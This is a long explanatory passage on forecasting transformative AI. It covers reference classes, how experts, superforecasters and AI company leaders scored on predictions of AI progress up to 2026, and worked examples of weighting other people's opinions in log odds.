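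The trend someone sees can depend on whose models they group together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, examines the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress at the frontier doubled in speed in 2024, but almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's progress didn't show a similar doubling until late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later. METR's explanation is that AI itself is now speeding up the research. Progress should settle at the new speed if the blogger is right, as it did at OpenAI, but could well keep accelerating if METR is right. The blogger's reference class has only one other member, OpenAI, but people will be able to check the prediction within a year or two.

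The choice of test also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, except on an index built from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. On that index, a single straight line fitted the data best.

The time-horizon trend has held up better under re-examination. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of three and a half months, an error that large would shift a forecast by only about four months. A bigger concern is whether equal multiples of task length are equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed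 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes, but this may not hold for tasks that take months, where there is little to measure.

### Choosing a class that holds up

With so many reference classes available, almost anyone can find one that supports their view. Ana's friends can say that technologies take decades to spread, and Ben's colleagues can say that horizons double every few months. The simplest protection is to choose the classes before working out what they imply. Ana and a friend could each name two, agree on start dates and units, and then calculate the forecasts. If either of them wants to drop a class after seeing the result, they should have to give a reason that would have convinced them beforehand.

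Averaging several classes also limits the damage from a bad choice. The calculations above gave 2.6%, 12%, 29% and 40% for the next ten years. Their plain average is 21%, or 15% if averaged in log odds. These figures come from the same seventy years and nearly the same formula, so they count as far fewer than four independent estimates. Adding a different sort of class, such as the time-horizon trend, would improve the average more than adding a fifth start date would.

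A class also deserves more trust if forecasts based on it have been accurate before. Anyone can check the 45% correction for railways against hundreds of completed lines. Forecasters have had only a few years to test trends in AI ability, and several of those trends changed speed during that time. Nobody has tested the growth-regime argument, because the last change of growth regime happened before anyone was making such forecasts.

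People still have to decide when the details of a case should override its class. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl warned that people make such exceptions too often, and that most of them leave people less accurate than the formula would have. A real exception is specific, other people can check it, and it would have been rare among the earlier cases. A feeling that this time is different doesn't meet this standard, since people had that feeling in 1965 too. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic meets it fairly well, because no earlier wave of enthusiasm about AI had anything like it.

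Ana can work out how strong her exception needs to be. If she starts from the 6.6% that Laplace's rule gives for 2031, she needs evidence that is about 21 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. If she counts from 2012, she starts at 25% and the evidence needs to be only 4.5 times as likely. Both starting points are somewhat high, because researchers in 1956 were trying to match human intelligence, and transforming society takes longer. Her friends' 5% is close to the 6.6%. If they have considered the past few years of AI progress and still give 5%, they must think the delay between matching human intelligence and transforming society fully offsets the evidence from that progress, and Ana can reasonably ask them why.

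## How insiders and outsiders have scored on AI progress

Since 2022 several groups have recorded forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026, and many of those dates have passed. Most forecasters, including experts, expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. This is evidence against a reply Ana's friends might make, that caution about AI has usually been right because enthusiasts have so often promised too much. The forecasters' record on how AI would affect the economy and public opinion is more mixed.

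### The forecasts of 2022

The test with the longest horizon comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and experts argued for months without converging. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Three were about AI's performance on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI achieved, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, experts averaged 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

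The results surprised both groups, but superforecasters much more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as one surprise or four. The experts had given each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and someone who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI would end up almost 99% sure that the experts' view was better. But all four results depended on rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is nearer 3, and the same person should be only about 75% sure.

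On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Both groups expected too much progress, but the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the AI experts may have scored well partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast.

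Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

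Accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks than the least accurate quarter, and every correlation between accuracy and those estimates was close to zero.

### Forecasters who expected AI soon

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast AI's progress over the following year. The 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals and others interested in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their one-year forecasts with what happened.

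| Question | Latest figure at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
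| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 participants, though it was forecasting only one year ahead. Its near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast made before the announcement. The earlier forecasts were therefore too low, while those made afterward were about ten points too high, and the two errors largely cancelled out in the overall median.

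Forecasters made their biggest error on revenue, and they were also overconfident about it. Of those who gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, only 58% included the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which based its $4.7 billion on an August figure for OpenAI. By December, the companies' combined rate had reached about $6.4 billion. But even someone who knew that and expected revenue to triple, as the more optimistic forecasters did, would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

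Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did better by less than a tenth of a point, while individual scores ranged from about -6 to 2. People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about timelines, so the small gap is not very surprising. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well a high benchmark score reflects the ability to do real work.

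The best-known forecasters with short timelines made errors in both directions. Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 entrants and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo did worst relative to the other entrants on RE-Bench, where he overestimated progress.

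### A broader panel falls behind

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is a better guide to what informed people in general expected. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 31% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters gave similar answers, while the public expected only 50% by 2030. The actual score was about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The median expert had given AI only a one-in-four chance of scoring above 93% by the end of 2030, and it passed that level more than four years early.

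In between, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the test's problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so scores on the older version may have been too low. The forecasts were about that version, and the 94% is probably from the new one. The panel still clearly underestimated progress, but perhaps by less than the gap between its forecasts and the 94%.

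The Forecasting Research Institute's next comparison is less reliable. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. The reader added that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. Experts underestimated progress whichever figure is right, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

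In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict AI's time horizon at the end of the year, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The record was an hour and a half when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a new Anthropic model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute notes that this was already close to both medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

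Mathematics brought the largest surprise. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that a mathematical institute selected in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or help substantially, by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers. More than 1,000 researchers answered a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, and according to Todd, their median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was even later, about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Rewording a question shifted the answer in an earlier AI Impacts survey by 69 years, so the 2054 date may be unreliable, but no plausible rewording would have brought it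 near 2026.

The panel's forecasts of AI's abilities kept missing in the same direction, which counts against it. A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, since someone who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to occur.

Some people predicted AI's advances in mathematics. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with doing so in July 2025, and reports that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". In January 2025 Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited this statement. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as company talk, and one cited the president of the institute behind the prize, who had said in June 2025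 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems. Hassabis was about right on the date, although a rival company, OpenAI, solved one first, so this insider's statement contained information that outsiders could have used.

### Checking a verdict on everyone

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, concludes from these results that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly. He includes himself among those who underestimated it, having given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

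This verdict is right in its direction, but some of the details need correcting. Todd writes that he predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The panel was asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he probably means 2025, in which case the miss was smaller than it looks. He also reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. Their estimate was too low because the institute had shown them a starting figure of 2% for 2024, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. They overestimated the growth, since they expected the share to double and, if the figures are comparable, it rose by only about 40%.

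In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than other groups did, but that may no longer be true. By spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to how the institute summarised another LEAP survey, but quotes its finding that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, earlier than other groups did. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI had probably already matched them. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

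In January 2026 Cotra, who already expected fast progress, named ten tasks in five areas, giving AI an 80% chance of managing each of five that year and a 20% chance for each of the others. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the mathematical olympiad. It had also proved results good enough for a leading journal, one of the 20% tasks, though it perhaps could not write the paper well. But Cotra could find no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding was far out of reach. Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but warned that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, a warning that applies to nearly every benchmark in this record.

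AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Looking back after the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" on the whole.

### What company leaders promised

None of these tests scores the staff of frontier AI companies separately. The closest we have to a record for insiders is the public predictions of their leaders and other prominent researchers, and much of that record looks bad. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had resolved five, four of them as misses.

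The oldest prediction is from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and the country is short of them. The website graded the prediction on demand for radiologists, but Hinton had forecast how well AI would read scans and based his career advice on that. The advice wouldn't have followed even if the forecast had been right, and a student who took it would have missed a growing profession.

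The other three misses are more recent. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It wasn't, and one LEAP panelist called the forecast "a fantastic dud". AI does now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the prediction came true there, but late. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce during 2025, a forecast vague enough that a more generous judge might have counted it as correct.

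The one hit came from a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano on whether AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky took the yes side, but he had given it a probability of only a little over 16%, compared with Christiano's 8%, so the result favours him by a factor of about two. A scorecard of hits and misses counts this as a clear success, just as it counts a leader's statement that something "might" happen as a failure if it doesn't. It also includes only predictions prominent enough for someone to log, and bold claims get more attention than sensible ones.

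Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months when company leaders say it will happen in six. This correction fits the prediction about code fairly well, but it is too loose to be much use for longer forecasts. Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027, made in January 2025, looked at most three years ahead. Multiplying three years by one to three gives a date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033. Ana's date of 2031 is in the middle of that range, so she can't use the correction to judge whether her 60% is too high.

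*AI 2027* is the work of forecasters who are now outsiders, but its scenario resembles what company leaders were saying. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. That is a good result for a forecast that many readers thought absurd, but the forecasters made that estimate themselves, and most of the dramatic events were still to come.

### Effects on the economy

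AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion a year for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year now looks too high, and he may have overcorrected after missing on benchmarks.

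Todd writes that, as of October 2026, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment in the wider economy. This is consistent with the $100 billion figure, which is only about a third of one percent of what the United States produces in a year. Murphy and colleagues describe research from 2025 that found small effects on overall employment and some evidence of less hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that AI investment accounted for about half of US growth in the first half of 2025. But that growth came from building data centres, not from other industries using AI to produce more.

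Growth figures are also too noisy to reveal a modest effect quickly. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?* (2026), models, betting markets and expert surveys all predicted growth of well over 2% for the last quarter of 2025. The first official figure was 1.4%, and statisticians later cut it to 0.5%. With forecast errors that large, nobody could have seen AI add or remove a few tenths of a point.

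The missing effects count against anyone who expected them by now, but fewer people did than sceptics sometimes suppose. Todd had predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, as had most forecasters. In May 2025, Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% in one to five years, a range that ends in 2030.

Earlier forecasters had made the same two mistakes. A review published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in an AI forecasting tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other measures, including, though less so, economic ones.

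### Experts and insiders in other fields

Other subjects have longer forecasting records than AI does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s, after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). By 2003 he had more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting on politics and economics. The typical expert did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended the recent past. Specialists were barely more accurate than well-read people from other fields, and the experts the media consulted most were less accurate than the rest.

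Tetlock's results are weaker evidence against trusting AI experts over generalists than they look, because his experts were forecasting elections, wars and economies, where knowing more about a country didn't help much. On AI benchmarks in 2022, the specialists beat the generalists. In both cases, forecasts that extended simple trends were hard to beat.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found that outside forecasters were about as accurate as intelligence analysts who could read classified reports when both groups used prediction markets. The common claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than the analysts rests on an uneven comparison. It compares a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where few people traded, with the best of several ways of combining the outsiders' forecasts. That method was an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and then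 made the combined forecast more extreme. The gap seems to come mostly from how the forecasts were combined, though the analysts' secret information still gave them no visible advantage.

Company earnings may be the closest parallel to AI. Managers know their own business and have an interest in how investors see it, while outside analysts rely on what the company publishes. Amy Hutton, Lian Fen Lee and Susan Shu compared the two groups' forecasts in *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (2012). Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on conditions inside the company that outsiders could hardly see, such as unusually high inventories. Analysts were more accurate when the company's fortunes followed the wider economy. By analogy, an engineer at an AI company should be better than outsiders at forecasting what next year's models will do, but lose that advantage on questions that depend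 on the world outside the company, such as hospitals and building permits.

### Which disagreements the record can settle

The scores mostly concern ability, and models that do well on tests have not yet been equally useful at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capability index. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the exception, since customers have paid more, and sooner, than either side expected.

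It is also hard to say how many of the failures in the record are independent. Epoch AI estimates that its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Anyone who missed this change would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and task length at once. Todd attributes many of his errors to it, because in early 2025 he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Earlier forecasts also shared an error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check which found that Cotra's and Davidson's influential models had both underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Respondents to Clarke's survey deferred to Cotra most, so this error probably passed into many other people's timelines.

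The surprise of reasoning models can't explain all of these underestimates. People underestimated AI progress in 2022, before reasoning models existed. The LEAP panel underestimated it again in the summer of 2025, when its members had known about these models for most of a year, and by the spring of 2026 AI had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress are correcting too slowly, so anyone who relies on panels like these for their view of AI's abilities should expect somewhat faster progress than the panels do. The adjustment should be modest, because forecasters also learn. LEAP's members have raised their estimates since 2025, and the AI Digest group was nearly right on most benchmarks.

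The record is least informative about catastrophe. Forecasters' accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit the subject poorly, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run ones. The next tournament questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

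Ben's 15% is open to challenge if it depends on AI's abilities levelling off soon, since people who expected that have done badly. If he instead expects institutions to be slow to use what AI can do, nothing that has happened by late 2026 counts strongly against him. The same distinction limits how far Ana can expect her friend at the hospital to move. The friend got 5% by multiplying a 50% chance that AI will be capable enough by a 10% chance that society will then change in time. The record of benchmark forecasts is a reason to raise the 50%, but even raising it to 100% would only bring the overall forecast to 10%.

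## Combining the opinions: two worked cases

Ana may have a fair idea of how reliable her friends are and still not know how far to move toward their opinions. Most people decide this by instinct, and experiments suggest that they usually move too little.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's, and could revise their answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. On average, they moved 27% of the way toward the other student's answer. A student who first said 1905 and then saw 1830 would settle on 1885 by moving that far. The final answers would have been most accurate if the students had moved 44% of the way on average.

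Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for anyone else's. In another experiment, the students who knew more history moved 33% of the way toward advice close to their own answer, but only 17% of the way toward distant advice. Ana's friends' forecasts are far from hers, so she may be tempted to discount them for that reason alone.

Across 129 datasets from experiments of this kind, people move an average of 39% of the way toward the advice, and 48% when they have reason to think it is good. When they know nothing about the adviser, they move 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. People may therefore move further toward advice on AI forecasts than on factual questions, such as those about the Suez Canal.

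The averages also don't show the different ways people use advice. Bednarik and Schultze's *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) reports that in four experiments published by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick in 2009, people chose one of the two estimates in close to half of the cases and averaged them in only about 20%. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 answers from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall. People seldom adopted the advice completely, but in some studies they ignored it more often than they compromised.

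A forecaster with only one adviser loses little accuracy by moving too little toward the advice. Yaniv's students reduced their average error from 56 years to 45 by giving some weight to the advice. Giving it the extra weight it deserved would have reduced their error by only another 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

The loss of accuracy can be greater with several advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This wastes a lot of information if the advisers are independent. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, two advisers are worth 1.11 independent opinions and eight are worth 1.21, so giving them nearly the same total weight is about right.

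These experiments use honest strangers with no reason to mislead anyone. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people who discount advice may be following a habit that protects them elsewhere, because trusting others too much can go very badly. The students also committed to an answer before seeing anyone else's. Someone who has never worked out a timeline may make the opposite mistake and adopt whatever the people around them believe.

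### Ana and her friends

Ana can do better than instinct by writing down how much weight each opinion deserves. Her own impression gets a weight of 1. A group of n people gets a weight of

w = q × n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

where r is the correlation between the members' errors and q is how reliable one member is compared with Ana. The rest of the formula is the group's effective number of opinions. If L is Ana's log odds and G is the group's, her combined log odds are (L + wG) / (1 + w). Each further group adds its own weighted log odds to the top and its weight to the bottom.

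The weights below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a question like this. Suppose Ana has twenty friends who all say 5%. Most of them tend to doubt dramatic predictions and have read much the same news, so she sets the correlation between their opinions at 0.8, which makes them equivalent to 1.23 independent opinions. Few have spent much time on the subject, so she sets each friend's reliability at 0.3. Their combined weight is 1.23 × 0.3, or 0.37.

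Ana's log odds are 0.41 and her friends' are -2.94. Combining them gives (0.41 - 0.37 × 2.94) / 1.37, which is about -0.50, or a probability of 38%. She moves 27% of the way toward her friends in log odds. This happens to match the average for Yaniv's students, but Ana moves so little because she thinks her friends know less about AI than she does, whereas the students were no more accurate than their advisers.

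She also wants to hear from people she doesn't know. The LEAP panel hasn't forecast transformative AI by 2031, so suppose a panel of experts says 15%. That is fairly high for a group like LEAP, whose average expert gives 35% for 2040, but such panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. If she gives the whole panel a weight of 1, the same as Ana, her forecast falls to about 26%.

The result depends heavily on the correlation she assumes. If her friends had worked out their forecasts separately and the correlation were only 0.2, the twenty of them would count as 4.2 independent opinions and would move her from 60% to about 19% even without the panel.

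### Why the weights take this form

An error here is the difference, in log odds, between someone's credence and the one they would reach by reading the available evidence perfectly. When two people's errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the most accurate combination weights each person's estimate in inverse proportion to their error variance. Bednarik and Schultze derive this for one person and one adviser. If your errors have three times the variance of your adviser's, your adviser's estimate should get 75% of the weight.

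Reliability is therefore a ratio of variances. A value of 0.3 means that a friend's errors have about 3.3 times the variance of Ana's and are typically about 1.8 times as large. Averaging the friends' forecasts reduces that variance by a factor of only 1.23 because their errors are so similar. Averaging in log odds also suits people who have mostly read the same evidence. If Ana's friends have evidence of their own, she should ask them what it is.

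The formula also needs people's independent impressions, to avoid counting anyone's opinion twice.

Ana doesn't need exact weights to benefit. With the assumptions above, the right weights would reduce her expected squared error by 27%. If she overrated her reliability relative to her friends threefold, she would move only 11% of the way toward them instead of 27%, but the error would still fall by 18%, according to Bednarik and Schultze's formula. Moving halfway would reduce it by 7.5%.

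### Ben and his colleagues

Ben starts at 15% and has thirty colleagues who say 75%. They read the same internal reports and talk to each other every day, so he sets the correlation at 0.7, which makes them worth 1.41 independent opinions. They know the technology well but have a stake in its success, so he counts each of them as 0.8 times as reliable as himself. Their total weight is 1.13, slightly more than his own weight of 1, so he moves to about 44%.

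Ana is now at 38% and Ben at 44%, so the order of their forecasts has reversed, even though neither fully adopted the views around them. This should worry them a little, because it means their forecasts depend partly on who they happen to know.

The expert panel would bring Ben down to 33%, compared with Ana's 26%. Ana and Ben could remove the remaining difference by sharing all their sources. Suppose they consider each other equally reliable, accept each other's weights, and combine their own impressions with those of the friends, the colleagues and the panel. They would both arrive at about 34%. Few people can recruit someone with the opposite problem, but anyone can look for capable forecasters whose views are unusual in their own circle.

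The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Assumption | Ana, with her friends | Ben, with his colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 38% | 44% |
| Only five people in the group | 38% | 43% |
| Correlation of 0.2 within the group | 19% | 62% |
| Each member as reliable as Ana or Ben | 19% | 48% |
| Each member a tenth as reliable | 51% | 20% |
| Ana's or Ben's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the group's average | 53% | 46% |
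| Expert panel at 15% added | 26% | 33% |

The number of people makes almost no difference, although it is probably what Ana and Ben notice most. In groups as close-knit as these, reliability matters most. Varying the reliability of Ana's friends from 0.1 to 1 moves her estimate from 51% to 19%, while any correlation between 0.5 and 1 keeps it between 31% and 41%. Correlation matters more than reliability only if it might be low.

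Reliability is also easy to misjudge. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. One famous failed prediction, such as Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, could therefore lower insiders' credibility more than several accurate ones raise it.

The most doubtful assumption is that Ana's and Ben's errors are independent of their groups'. Ana lives among her friends, and they may all have overlooked the same thing. Averaging can't remove an error that both sides share, so the more accurate side should get more weight. With a correlation of 0.5, Ana should stay at 53%, because the formula treats her as more accurate than her friends' average. Ben should move slightly further than before, because his colleagues' average is a little more accurate than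 he is.

The formula also assumes that nobody's forecast is biased. If Ben thinks self-interest and selection have doubled his colleagues' odds, he should treat their 75% as 60%, which would bring him to 35% instead of 44%. He would need evidence for the size of that correction, and he should ask whether his own 15% is biased the other way.

Combining opinions can also make people too confident in the result. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) proposes that people put too much trust in agreement between opinions that aren't independent, and so can feel more confident in less accurate judgements. Ana shouldn't treat 26% as more precise than the guesses that produced it.

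### A choice made in public

The blogger Scott Alexander faced a decision like Ana's when the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came out. He had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about a third. The median AI expert in the tournament gave 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Even for extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

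Alexander considered two ways to decide how far to move. He could judge for himself whether the results were a good reason to change his mind, or he could treat himself as one more person who disagrees with the experts, like people who believe the moon landings were faked. The trouble with the first approach is that those people also rely on their own judgement. But if nobody ever trusted their own judgement over the experts', the experts' mistakes would be much harder to correct.

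The result of Ana's formula depends heavily on the weights. If the AI experts and the superforecasters each get a weight of 0.3, someone who starts at one in three should move to about 11%. If each group gets a weight of 1, they should move to about 4%. A plain average of the three probabilities would be 12%. Averaging in log odds gives very low estimates a lot of influence, which makes sense only if people can tell a 0.4% chance from a 2% chance. There is little reason to think they can for a catastrophe that has never happened.

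Several tournament participants responded to Alexander with accounts that affect how much weight the forecasts should get. A biology specialist said they had gone along with everyone else's predictions on AI because they had little to contribute. Another participant said they weren't a superforecaster but believed the organisers had counted them as one. In a separate discussion, a participant suspected that many others had been reluctant to go above the estimates of about 10% in the background material. If behaviour like this was common, there were fewer independent forecasts than participants, and some participants were less reliable than their titles implied. However, these are only a few accounts, and people unhappy with the tournament may have been more likely to write.

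Some of Alexander's readers objected to comparing experts on extinction with airline pilots, whom a passenger would be foolish to overrule. Pilots land planes every day, and everyone can see whether they succeed. Alexander mentioned a compromise in which he would act on a forecast that took the experts into account but keep his own estimate unchanged, so that others wouldn't count the same opinions twice. This is close to separating an independent impression from an all-things-considered belief.

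### Adding an AI forecaster

Ana could also ask an AI system for a forecast. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best specialised systems now match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, and general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised ones. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals still narrowly beat AI systems in the spring 2026 comparison by Metaculus, a forecasting website.

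Part of Ana's forecast is conditional. She gives a 75% chance that society will be transformed by the end of 2031 if AI becomes capable enough. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

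Causal questions are harder still. Forecasting what will happen if a new law passes isn't quite enough to establish whether the law would delay transformative AI, because lawmakers may be more likely to pass it if progress is already fast. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to study how well AI systems distinguish causal questions from conditional ones. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

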